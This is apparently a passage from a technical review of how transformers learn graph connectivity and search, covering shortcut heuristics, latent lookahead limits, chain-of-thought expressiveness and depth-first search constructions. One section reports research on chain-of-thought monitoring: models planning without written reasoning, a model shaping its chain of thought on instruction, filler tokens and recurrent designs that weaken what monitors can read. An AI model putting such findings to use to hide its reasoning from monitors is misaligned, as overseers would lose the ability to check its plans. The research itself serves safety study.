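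Early in training, nearly all connected pairs have a low q, so both channels grow. In a one-layer model trained on eight-vertex graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the algorithmic channel brings q close to 1 for the connected pairs within its reach, and those pairs stop increasing the heuristic's weight. The unconnected pairs continue to reduce it, so the weight shrinks. By contrast, the Clever Hans cheat on star graphs works on every training example, so it never causes an error that could remove it.

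Pairs more than 3^d edges apart upset this balance. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero whatever its weights are, so q stays close to zero and the factor stays very large. Only the heuristic channel can reduce the loss on these pairs, so training strengthens it. The resulting shortcut also affects pairs the algorithm could have handled.

Ye and colleagues prove that training on a connected graph with such distant pairs always pushes the model towards the heuristic, since the graph has no unconnected pairs to counteract this. The result applies to hardly any of the graphs in the main experiment, because with 20 vertices and an edge probability of 8%, about four vertices per graph have no edges. For disconnected graphs, the outcome depends on the balance between the two sums. Ye and colleagues also prove that if the unconnected pairs dominate, training with a penalty on large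 weights removes the heuristic completely. But this condition depends on the partly trained model as well as the data, so the theorem doesn't specify how many distant pairs are too many.

### Keeping the training graphs within reach

The theory suggests preventing the shortcut by training only on graphs whose diameter is at most 3^d. Ye and colleagues first tested this on simplified one-layer models, which can connect vertices up to three edges apart, using 4,096 training graphs of eight vertices. The algorithmic channel's share of the sum of squared weights rose to nearly 100%, and the heuristic channel barely grew.

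The limit has to match the model's reach. They varied the largest diameter allowed in training and tested the one-layer model on pairs of chains:

| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | solved | failed |
| 3 | good accuracy | good accuracy |
| 4 | poor accuracy | poor accuracy |

Training graphs with a diameter of 4 include pairs of nodes too far apart for the model to connect, which brings back the degree-counting shortcut. With a diameter of 2, the model never needs its full reach, so it doesn't learn to use it. With the limit set at 3, the method worked for edge probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.32.

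The remedy also worked for the ordinary two-layer transformer from the first experiment. The model generalized to pairs of chains with up to ten vertices each and to pairs of cliques when trained only on 20-vertex graphs with a diameter of at most 9, but not when trained on unrestricted graphs. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the architecture stayed the same and the restricted data contained fewer kinds of graphs.

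The restriction probably removed only a small part of the data. Two vertices are ten edges apart only if the shortest path between them contains eleven of the 20 vertices, which is unusual in a random graph. But when Ye and colleagues mixed some distant pairs into the training data of the one-layer model, it still solved every pair of chains as long as the algorithmic channel held more than about 90% of the weight. It isn't clear why a small share of distant pairs was harmless in this experiment but decisive in the other.

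Such mixtures are hard to fit into the formal theory, which treats any score above zero as a connection. Every vertex has a degree of at least 1, so even a tiny positive weight on the heuristic would make every pair count as connected. The trained models can have negative weights, which may be how they cancel small heuristic scores.

Adding layers doesn't make up for poorly chosen training data. A three-layer model can reach 27 edges, and connected vertices in a 20-vertex graph are at most 19 edges apart, so every training graph is within reach. But the deeper models in the first experiment also failed. Ye and colleagues point to the lack of graphs that require a model's full reach. This explanation fits the results for a diameter of 2, but it comes from experiments and doesn't follow from the analysis of the two forces. Avoiding distant pairs therefore seems necessary in some cases but not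 sufficient.

Saparov and colleagues used balanced training graphs to correct the opposite fault, because ordinary random graphs gave their model too few hard examples. In both cases, the most useful training problems are about as hard as the model can manage.

Applying this to a language model would be difficult. Even the "ordinary" transformer in these experiments received a complete adjacency matrix and used the simplified attention scores, whereas a language model has to assemble the graph from a list of edges, usually with a causal mask. Restricting its training data would also require knowing how far the model can reach and how many steps each example requires. A short program can compute the diameter of a random graph, but most text has no comparable measure.

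### An earlier case in logical reasoning

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found a similar shortcut in BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. Each problem listed facts and rules, each rule having one to three premises, and BERT had to decide whether a given statement followed. The proofs took up to six steps. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solves all such problems of up to ten steps, which shows that the architecture was capable of the task.

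Two methods were used to generate the problems. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random, then computes which statements are true. The labels-first method randomly assigns each statement a label of true or false, then draws rules that agree with those labels. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different probabilities. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent by the number of reasoning steps.

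| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model trained on both kinds of problems scored 95.6% on six-step problems of the same kinds, but only 55.2% on problems from a slightly changed version of the labels-first method.

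One shortcut was to count the rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, just as adding an edge to a graph can connect vertices but never separate them. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of rules-first problems with 80 rules, compared with 49.9% of those with 38. Zhang and colleagues then built a training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not help predict the answer. Accuracy on six-step labels-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so counting rules explained part of the failure.

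Removing every such clue is impractical. Balancing this one required generating ten times as many problems as the final set contained. The number of facts and the average rule length are also clues, and combinations are stronger than single clues. For one combination of all three, the answer was "true" 99.1% of the time, and balancing it would take at least 55.6 times as many problems.

Restricting graphs to a model's reach avoids this work, because the clue can stay in the data while the model remains able to solve the problems without it. But BERT learned the shortcuts even though its training problems were already within reach, needing at most six steps when the hand-written weights allow ten. Like the one-layer model that never saw a diameter of 3, BERT may have needed training problems at the limit of its reach, which would be ten steps. Zhang and colleagues did not train on proofs that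 long.

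## How far language models look ahead without writing anything down

Language models can plan a few steps ahead in a single forward pass, but they struggle to learn longer searches when every training problem has the same lookahead. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models learned to search star graphs with a lookahead of at most 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 7 with solved examples in its prompt. They infer that models must write down longer plans, where a monitor can read them. This inference is less well supported than their experimental results, because models trained on a mix of lookaheads search much deeper and newer models do far more without written reasoning.

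### The task and two measures

The model reads a shuffled list of edges and outputs the first vertex of the arm that ends at the goal. It doesn't write the rest of the path, so it can't learn later vertices by copying, as models do under teacher forcing. All graphs in a training run have the same lookahead. If the model traces just part of the arm, its answer is still wrong, so training rewards only a complete search.

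Guessing works better on stars with few arms. To compare stars fairly, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/b) / (1 − 1/b)

Skill is 0 for guessing among the start node's neighbours and 1 for perfect performance. An accuracy of 70% is therefore a skill of 0.4 with two arms but 0.67 with ten.

Their second measure, latent planning capacity, is a yes-or-no result for each lookahead. They test stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. A model has the capacity at a given lookahead if it beats guessing on at least one of these five arm counts, by a margin that luck would produce at most once in 100,000 tests. On 100 graphs with ten arms, guessing gets about 10 right and 26 is enough to pass, so a model can count as reaching a lookahead where it is usually wrong.

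The threshold can also understate how far a model looks ahead. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved about 25 of 100 ten-armed graphs at a lookahead of 6, one fewer than the threshold requires, so its official limit is 5. Yet at a lookahead of 6 it scored above chance with every number of arms. Its five skill scores correspond to a total of about 207 right answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing.

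### What each model learned

The small transformer has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters and was trained from scratch. The others were pretrained language models. For each model and lookahead, the table shows the number of arm counts, out of five, at which the model beat guessing after training at that lookahead. A dash means the combination was not tested.

| Model | Training graphs | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 6 |
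|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Success was almost all or nothing for the fine-tuned models, with a skill of at least 0.96 wherever one beat guessing. OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues switched its reasoning off and put three solved examples of the same size in the prompt. Its average skill was 0.82 at a lookahead of 5 and 0.63 at 6. It beat guessing at 7 but not at 8. Xu and colleagues treat 7 as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn, since the other models did at least as well with fine-tuning as with examples.

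The exact limits are less certain than the general pattern. Qwen3-32B solved a lookahead of 5 with four or five arms but not with two or three, and GPT-4o failed only with four. These gaps don't follow any obvious order of difficulty, so whether a model learns the strategy may depend partly on chance, and more training runs might raise the limits. GPT-4o also had only 100 training graphs. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, because performance drops from perfect to guessing when the lookahead grows by one. But a sudden drop would also be expected if training had stopped on a long plateau, like the one in the earlier work on discrete diffusion, which used as many as 50 million training graphs.

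### Failures of breadth and failures of lookahead

During training, the model first learns to name any neighbour of the start node, which brings its accuracy to 1/b. It then either finds the full strategy, and its accuracy on new graphs jumps to nearly 100%, or memorizes the training graphs, and its accuracy on new ones stays at 1/b.

More arms generally make the first phase longer. With ten arms, the small transformer never completed it and did worse than guessing among the neighbours. Xu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Pretrained models completed the first phase and failed only in the second. Scale therefore helped much more with breadth than with lookahead. Qwen 2.5-7B, thousands of times larger than the small transformer, handled ten arms easily but also got no further than a lookahead of 3.

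The size of the graph doesn't explain the failures either. GPT-4o solved stars with ten arms of length 3, which have 31 vertices, but not stars with two arms of length 6, which have 13.

Enlarging the small transformer didn't help either. Versions with 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or wider vectors all failed at a lookahead of 4, and some also got worse at 3. In theory, eight layers should be plenty. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a construction in which a transformer with d layers looks 1 + 2^(d−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps for eight layers. That construction has no causal mask and its width grows with the graph, so it doesn't carry over exactly, but it makes it unlikely that the small transformer stopped at 3 because it had too few layers.

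### Searching backwards and stopping too early

To see how the small transformer searches, Xu and colleagues measured the share of the final token's attention to edges that fell on the correct arm. Evenly spread attention would give a share of 1/b, where b is the number of arms. The share stayed close to 1/b in every failed case but was well above it in the successful cases with three or more arms. In those successful cases, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers to edges progressively closer to the start.

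With two arms, the share was about one half even when the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may follow one arm from the start and choose the other if it doesn't find the goal. This is speculative, because they observed attention but didn't intervene on it, and the final token could also be reading results that other tokens had computed.

The language models' mistakes are consistent with backward search. Xu and colleagues took each model trained on the hardest stars it could solve and tested it on stars with longer arms. Many wrong answers were vertices on the correct arm other than the first one. For Qwen 2.5-7B, these made up 95% of all errors. For example, a model that had learned from arms of length 3 to go back two vertices from the goal would answer 3 instead of 1 on the arm 0→1→2→3→4→5. Models that never got past the first training phase didn't make such errors.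 In more capable models, these errors made up a smaller share of the total, perhaps because those models learn several strategies at once.

### Executing a strategy and discovering it

A model trained only on a lookahead of 5 still did better than chance at 6, 7 and 8, while models trained on those lookaheads learned nothing. (Xu and colleagues give 8 as the overall limit, but they also say GPT-4o managed four steps beyond its training length, which would be 9.) The network can evidently carry out a longer search than it can learn from scratch.

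Two control experiments support this. In the first, models learned to write the path from the goal back to the first vertex before answering. The Qwen models converged within about 20 training updates and solved almost all star graphs with a lookahead of 20, the longest tested. This method suits star graphs because the path back from the goal never branches.

The second control started from these written paths and removed one vertex at a time, beginning at the goal, until only the answer was left. The small transformer then solved two-armed stars with a lookahead of 6 in a single forward pass, twice its previous limit. It still failed at 7, and with three or more arms its limit was 3, so execution is also limited.

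Xu and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile two earlier results. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure on star graphs, but they didn't test lookaheads below 4, and the small transformer fails at 4 too. Saparov and colleagues reported near-perfect search over at least 15 steps, but their training graphs had mixed lookaheads. Those models could build long searches from short ones, whereas training with a fixed lookahead provides no shorter searches to build on.

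Saparov's models are hard to compare directly because they also trained on several thousand times as many graphs and had no causal mask. Frydenlund's experiments are better evidence because small star graphs became learnable when the arms varied in length and the rest of the training stayed similar. Huang, Zhou and colleagues showed that changing the training signal also works, using multi-token prediction at a fixed lookahead of 4. The limit of 3 to 5 steps is therefore specific to training with one lookahead and only the first vertex as the target.

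### The case for monitoring chains of thought

AI companies use monitors, often other language models, to read an agent's chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage. This works only if the important reasoning appears there. A model may write its reasoning down because it can't solve the task otherwise, or only out of habit. Further training could remove the written reasoning in the second case, but not in the first.

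Xu and colleagues argue that models have to write long plans in their chain of thought, unless someone teaches them to plan without it. Searching a star graph only requires repeating one look-up, and there are no misleading clues. If models can't discover a seven-step search even on this task, they are unlikely to discover more complicated hidden plans when training rewards only the outcome.

The paper mostly makes this claim conditional on similar limits applying beyond star graphs. An appendix goes further and says the work confirms the necessity, but results from one kind of puzzle can't confirm that. The paper also acknowledges that real tasks contain partial clues that could make hidden strategies easier to find.

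Two studies of ordinary text suggest that language models plan only a short way ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked inside Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for representations of words the models were about to use. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" already represents that word when it chooses "an" over "a". This ability grew with model size, and models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to predict later reasoning from models' internal vectors and also found a short planning horizon. Both studies describe what models do when they are free to write, and models might plan further ahead if they had to do it silently.

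The limit also applies separately to the hidden computation for each token, so a model can begin another short search every time it writes one. An ordinary transformer can't chain these searches into one long plan without passing intermediate results through the text, but many harmful actions may not need a long plan.

### Training on problems of many lengths

The curriculum experiments described earlier, in which Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to reach a lookahead of 256, are the most direct challenge to the idea that hidden planning must be shallow. Without a curriculum, the model still reached 128 when it trained on lookaheads drawn evenly from 1 up to the maximum. A language model far smaller than GPT-4o can therefore search more than a hundred steps ahead without written reasoning, as long as some of its training problems are easy.

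This matters because ordinary training data contains problems of many lengths. Xu and colleagues deliberately excluded easier problems from their experiments to isolate discovery, so their results don't show what a model would learn from a more varied collection. But Huang, Nickell and colleagues note that problems with very long lookaheads are rare in real reasoning data, which is why they had to generate theirs. Ordinary training may therefore include the easier problems a model could learn from first, but few of the harder ones.

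They also tested whether the ability carries over to other tasks. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a curriculum of lookaheads up to 48 and compared it with a model trained with the same compute but no curriculum. The curriculum model did better on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. On one version of ProofWriter, a test of multi-step deduction, it scored 54.9% against 40.6%. On the graph questions of NLGraph it scored slightly lower, 43.7% against 46.2%, a difference that could be chance. Each result comes from a single training run. The transfer seems real but uneven, and doesn't amount to a general ability to plan without writing anything down.

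### Newer models

GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in the star-graph experiments. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests from September 2026, covers a later OpenAI model. Without using any reasoning tokens, Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a task that required up to ten chained look-ups. Tracing an arm of a star graph back from the goal takes a similar chain, so the result suggests that Astra can carry out a longer hidden search than GPT-5.4 managed. Astra's limit could be much higher, because the test included no chains longer than ten. The test did not use star graphs, and it doesn't show how Astra acquired the ability.

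Astra did much worse on puzzles that involve weighing alternatives. It solved 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine a number grid with arithmetic. Questions that require chaining remembered facts also seem harder than the look-up task, at least for earlier models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones without writing anything first. A single number for how far a model looks ahead would hide these differences.

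The Astra tests also gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for its time horizon without written reasoning, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. This estimate depends on adding ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks on which Astra scores zero. Without them, the best fit for short-answer tasks is 2.5 hours, because Astra had nearly perfect scores on many of the real benchmarks.

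The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

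Adding meaningless text to a prompt can also improve accuracy. When the experimenters added the numbers from 1 to 500, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. This filler resembles the padding tokens in the theory of connectivity, and a monitor would learn nothing from reading it.

OpenAI's findings partly support the argument for monitoring chains of thought. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Astra can also control what it writes there. When instructed to follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, it complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. But OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.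 OpenAI concludes that the risk of evading monitors may be largely confined to harmful tasks that need little written reasoning.

Astra thus still seems to need visible reasoning for harder tasks, but it can now do more tasks without writing anything down. Monitors can also check the model's actions. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that could read both Astra's actions and its chain of thought caught nearly every attempt.

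### Designs that reason without text

A change of architecture could remove the limit on hidden steps more thoroughly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the longest chain of operations that a standard transformer can perform without passing through text as roughly

d · (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 17)

where w is the width and N the length of the input. Doubling the width adds only four operations per layer, so ordinary scaling lengthens the chain slowly. If a model instead feeds its internal vectors back into itself, the total is multiplied by the number of such steps. A thousand of them would allow a hidden computation a thousand times as long. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design of this kind, which carries a hidden state from one generated token to the next and can still train on all positions in parallel.

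Astra's reported use of looped layers is a smaller step in this direction. Kahn's 2026 *Fortune* article, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes critics who worry less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that monitoring may become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's computation could plausibly be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's previous best models, but say it is unclear why Astra is harder to monitor.

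Training doesn't necessarily make use of extra room for hidden computation. The small transformer did no better on star graphs with 32 layers than with 8. But developers can help a latent-reasoning model learn strategies it might not discover alone. Xu and colleagues point out that Coconut, a latent-reasoning method, starts from written reasoning and gradually moves it into the model's internal vectors. The small transformer doubled its lookahead in much the same way, so the difficulty models have in discovering hidden plans would offer little protection against models trained like this.

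## Writing the search out step by step

In theory, a transformer of fixed depth can decide connectivity on graphs of any size if it writes out its steps first. Two layers are enough for depth-first search, provided the vectors grow with the graph. The text also gets longer with the number of vertices the search visits. But training doesn't reliably produce this ability. Small models had more trouble learning to write out a search as graphs grew, and their success depended heavily on the kind of steps in their training texts.

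### What written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a fixed-depth transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. N is again the input length in tokens.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute | Directed connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if NL is not contained in TC⁰ |
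| About log N | Only problems in L | No, if NL is larger than L |
| About N | At least everything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can decide in one pass over the input | Unsettled by these results |
| About N² | At least everything a Turing machine can decide in that many steps | Yes |
| Any fixed power of N | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Yes |

A few written steps therefore add little. The positive results come from simulating a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer whose head moves along a tape one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token per machine step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To produce the next token, the transformer has to find out which symbol is now under the head:

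1. One attention head averages all the moves so far, which gives the head's position divided by the number of tokens.
2. Another looks up the most recent token written when the head was at the same position.
3. The feed-forward module combines that symbol with the current state and picks the next step.

The look-up is awkward because the averages have different denominators. Position 6 is stored as 6/10 at the tenth token but as 6/40 at the fortieth. Merrill and Sabharwal put the position x at token i into the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scale it to length 1. The scaling cancels i, so the dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the positions are equal.

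This construction needs idealized attention, a slightly modified normalization step, and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. It also uses many tokens. A Turing machine has to move along its tape one cell at a time, so a program that takes T steps on an ordinary computer can take about T² on the tape, and the transformer writes a token for each of them. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* by simulating the ordinary computer directly. Each of its steps then takes about log²(N + T) tokens, or log(N + T) if the program never multiplies or divides. A program of a million steps would take between 20 and 400 million tokens instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors. This makes textbook methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths feasible in principle.

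Little further improvement is possible, since writing down a w-bit number takes about w tokens from a fixed alphabet. But the saving requires either vectors that widen slowly with the length of the text or a change of architecture, such as an added recurrent layer.

### Depth-first search in two layers

A construction designed for graphs can be much simpler than a general simulation. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi build a transformer that writes one vertex for each move of a depth-first search. The search enters each vertex other than the start at most once and backs out of it at most once, so it takes at most 2(n − 1) moves on a graph with n vertices.

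The first layer copies information from each token to the next. The token for the end of an edge then also contains its beginning, and each vertex in the written trace also contains the vertex before it. The second layer has two attention heads, which score the candidates for the next move:

- The forward head adds c₁ to every vertex the current one has an edge to, and subtracts c₁ from a vertex each time it occurs in the trace. Only unvisited children keep a positive score.
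- The backtracking head looks at past moves into and out of the current vertex. It adds c₂ to the vertex that each arrival came from and subtracts c₂ from the vertex that each departure went to. A completed trip to a child involves one of each, so the two cancel and only the parent keeps a positive score.

Because c₁ is larger than c₂, the model backs up only if the current vertex has no unvisited child. For example, in the graph with edges 0→1, 0→2, 1→3, 2→3 and 2→4, with start 0 and goal 4, vertex 3 is a dead end.

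| Trace so far | Forward head favours | Backtracking head favours | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | – | 1 (2 would also be valid) |
| 0 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 1 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 3 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 3 1 0 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 0 1 3 1 0 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The search takes six moves to reach a goal two steps away. In the last row, vertex 2 has edges to both 3 and 4, but the search has already visited 3, so the score for 3 cancels. A model that didn't track visited vertices might enter the dead end again.

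One layer can do this only if it is much larger. Ma and Sojoudi define size as heads × width × precision, which is the number of bits that one attention layer can deliver to a single position. They consider just one part of DFS, in which the current vertex has exactly one outgoing edge and the model has to name that edge's endpoint. A single layer needs a size at least proportional to the number of edges for this part, which is around n² in a dense graph.

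In the proof, one person knows a long list of bits and may send a single message to another, who wants to read one of them. If the sender doesn't know which bit, the message must be about as long as the list. A single attention layer is in the sender's position because the beginning and end of each edge are in separate tokens that no earlier layer has joined. With two layers, the first joins them, and a size of about n·log n is enough for the whole DFS. For 1,000 vertices, that is roughly 10,000 instead of a million, again ignoring constants. Running time and the number of weights still grow as n² in both cases.

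More layers let the model avoid some wrong turns. With d ≥ 3 layers, it can check before each move whether any unvisited child leads to the goal within the look-ahead of 1 + 2^(d−3) steps mentioned earlier. That is 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps for three, four, five and six layers. On the example graph, a three-layer model at vertex 0 would find that the goal is one step beyond 2 and would write 0, 2, 4. If the goal is too far from every child, the model falls back on ordinary DFS, so looking ahead doesn't guarantee a short path or a quicker search in the worst case.

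### Whether training finds the search

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer search, and they supply machine-checked versions of all their proofs. But the result starts from a model that is already largely built:

- The first layer stays fixed at the hand-made copying rule.
- In the second layer, training changes only the queries and keys, which determine where each head attends. What the heads do with the information they find is fixed.
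- All training examples use the same graph with the vertices renumbered. A short chain leads to a hub with several dead ends, and the goal is unreachable, so the search has to visit and leave every dead end.
- The initial weights are tiny and follow a particular pattern. If they are all equal instead, the backtracking head may never become active.

Under these assumptions, the error goes to zero on every graph with n vertices, including graphs with cycles that look nothing like the training graph. Ma and Sojoudi confirmed this on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs with 16 vertices. The model was slowest to learn states in which the current vertex also has an edge back to its parent. The model's weight matrices have one row per vertex, so the theorem doesn't cover graphs larger than those in training.

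Saparov and colleagues trained entire models from scratch and got less encouraging results. In their DFS task, the model receives the edge list and the vertices visited so far, and must output the next vertex. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, as the theory suggests, but learning became harder as graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger models learned from fewer examples than smaller ones but needed far more computation in total.

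The trace format probably made this task harder than the one in the proof. Saparov's traces leave out the steps back from a dead end. On the example graph, the trace would be 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, so after the dead end the model has to compute in one forward pass that 1 has no other children, that 0 does, and that 2 is one of them. Ma and Sojoudi's model writes 1 and then 0 before choosing 2. Long jumps back, like long lookaheads, were rare in ordinary random graphs. Inserting blank tokens at random places in the training traces helped a seven-layer model learn the traces, but it didn't solve the problem with larger graphs.

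A second task, selection-inference, splits each jump into two steps: the model first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, then names one of that vertex's unvisited children. Four-layer models also struggled with this as graphs grew, and increasing the model size didn't help on graphs of up to 45 vertices. On large graphs, they were good at selecting the vertex but poor at naming the child. The forward head in the two-layer construction names an unvisited child, so the models seem to have had trouble learning this step rather than too few layers to perform it. The two results are compatible because the proof gives the model the copying layer and a favourable start, while Saparov's models had to learn everything in training.

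Written search is much easier to learn on star graphs, where the Qwen models of Xu and colleagues quickly mastered searches of 20 steps. A search back from the goal has only one edge to follow at each step, so the model just looks up the edge that leads into the vertex it has just written. It can ignore the rest of its text, whereas DFS requires it to compare every candidate with the whole trace. Searching backward is also much shorter. With ten arms of length 20, it takes 20 look-ups, while a DFS from the start could take 380 moves if it goes down and back up all nine wrong arms first. In the example graph above, two edges lead into vertex 3, so a model searching backward from there would still have to choose between them.

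### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use its tokens on one long chain of thought or on many short ones whose answers it combines. Voting among chains of constant length cannot overcome the fixed-depth limit, as described in the theory of connectivity. To study chains of other lengths, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which a chain can only look up the neighbours of one vertex at a time, and its length limits the number of lookups. They have experimental support for this simplification, but no proof that it holds for transformers.

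In the simplest case, the graph is two separate paths of equal length, and the model must decide which of two end points is on the same path as the start. If each path has 100 edges, 99 questions are enough, but with 49 or fewer the answer is right exactly half the time.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also construct "bridge" graphs on which chains fail even when they are longer than the shortest path. A bridge graph is a row of junctions, with a short road and a long road between neighboring junctions. The searcher starts at one end and can't tell the roads apart in advance. Suppose the long roads are twice as long as the short ones and the shortest route has 100 edges. A searcher who picks roads at random covers about 150 edges on average. With many junctions, chains much shorter than 150 questions do barely better than guessing, and a majority vote needs exponentially many of them to be reliable.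 A single chain of somewhat more than 200 questions almost always succeeds.

In the experiments, four-layer transformers were each trained on one of three kinds of text, with the same number of training tokens. The graphs had dead ends as well as short and long paths. One model was trained only on shortest paths, another on paths found by DFS with the wrong turns removed, and a third on every vertex in the order in which DFS first visited it. On graphs with five junctions, the third model always wrote a valid search that ended at the right goal. The shortest-path model did so in 0.0% of cases, and the model trained on DFS paths without wrong turns did so in 11.16%.

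The model trained on shortest paths had apparently learned to pick roads at random. There are three roads to choose from at the first junction and four at each later one, where the unused road back is also an option. A random choice is right every time with probability

1/(3 · 4⁴) = 1/768

and the model's accuracy followed this formula as the number of junctions varied. At that rate, one would need about 1,770 sampled chains for a 90% chance that at least one is correct, plus a program to recognize it. The exponential gap depends on this inability to look ahead. A model that could see to the end of each road would need neither long chains nor many samples, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the best possible models for short chains.

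Language models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a smaller bridge graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting helped only beyond that point. Once chains were long enough, making them longer helped less and less, and extra samples became more worthwhile.

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write longer chains by itself. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the model trained on paths without wrong turns, let it attempt 500,000 problems and trained it further on the attempts that reached the goal. Some of these contained backtracking, which had never appeared in its training data. After four rounds, its success rate on graphs with three junctions had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%, and it was writing longer chains made of easier steps.

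### Which steps to show in training

A transformer doesn't necessarily learn best from the most efficient search, even when every training text contains a complete and correct search. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained a three-layer transformer to find the paths with the lowest total weight in graphs whose vertices are arranged in up to seven columns, with edges only from one column to the next. Each step of the training text gives a partial path and its total weight.

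The efficient texts use dynamic programming. They finish one column before starting the next, so the cheapest path to each vertex is known before the search builds on it and never needs revising. This takes 33 steps on average. The inefficient texts search depth-first. They keep extending the current path and go back whenever a cheaper route turns up, which raises the average to 58 steps.

When each model was trained on 128 million tokens, the one trained on depth-first texts found the lowest-weight path more often than the one trained on efficient texts, although its training data covered about a third fewer graphs. The gap widened when both were trained on the same number of graphs. A third model, trained on texts that explored in random order, did worst, although its texts, at 43 steps, were also longer than the efficient ones.

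Extra length alone doesn't explain the advantage. When Alberghi and colleagues repeated every step of the efficient texts, accuracy fell slightly. When they repeated steps at random instead, the trained model often got stuck in loops. If it always wrote its most probable token, it averaged 231 steps and found the cheapest path only 18% of the time. Adding some randomness to its choice of tokens broke the loops and raised the success rate to 81%.

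They suggest that depth-first texts are easier to learn because each step continues the previous one, making the next token more predictable. The models trained on these texts were more confident in their predictions, but this is a correlation in one small model with an invented vocabulary. The advantage is also limited to training, and the depth-first model still has to write about 75% more steps to answer a question.

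### Many vertices in one vector

A written token names one vertex, so a written search has to explore branches one after another. Continuous chain of thought, in which the model reads back its own final vector instead of a token, removes this restriction. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that one such vector can hold all the vertices a search has reached. If V_c is the set of vertices at most c steps from the start and u_v is the vector for vertex v, then thought number c is

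(1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c

A two-layer transformer can produce each thought from the one before. The first layer joins the two ends of every edge. In the second, the current thought attends to all edges that begin at a vertex it contains and adds their endpoints. The feed-forward module then removes noise and gives all the vertices equal weight. Each step from one thought to the next is therefore one round of BFS. On the example graph with the dead end, where DFS needed six moves, the first thought contains vertices 0, 1 and 2, and the second contains all five vertices, including the goal.

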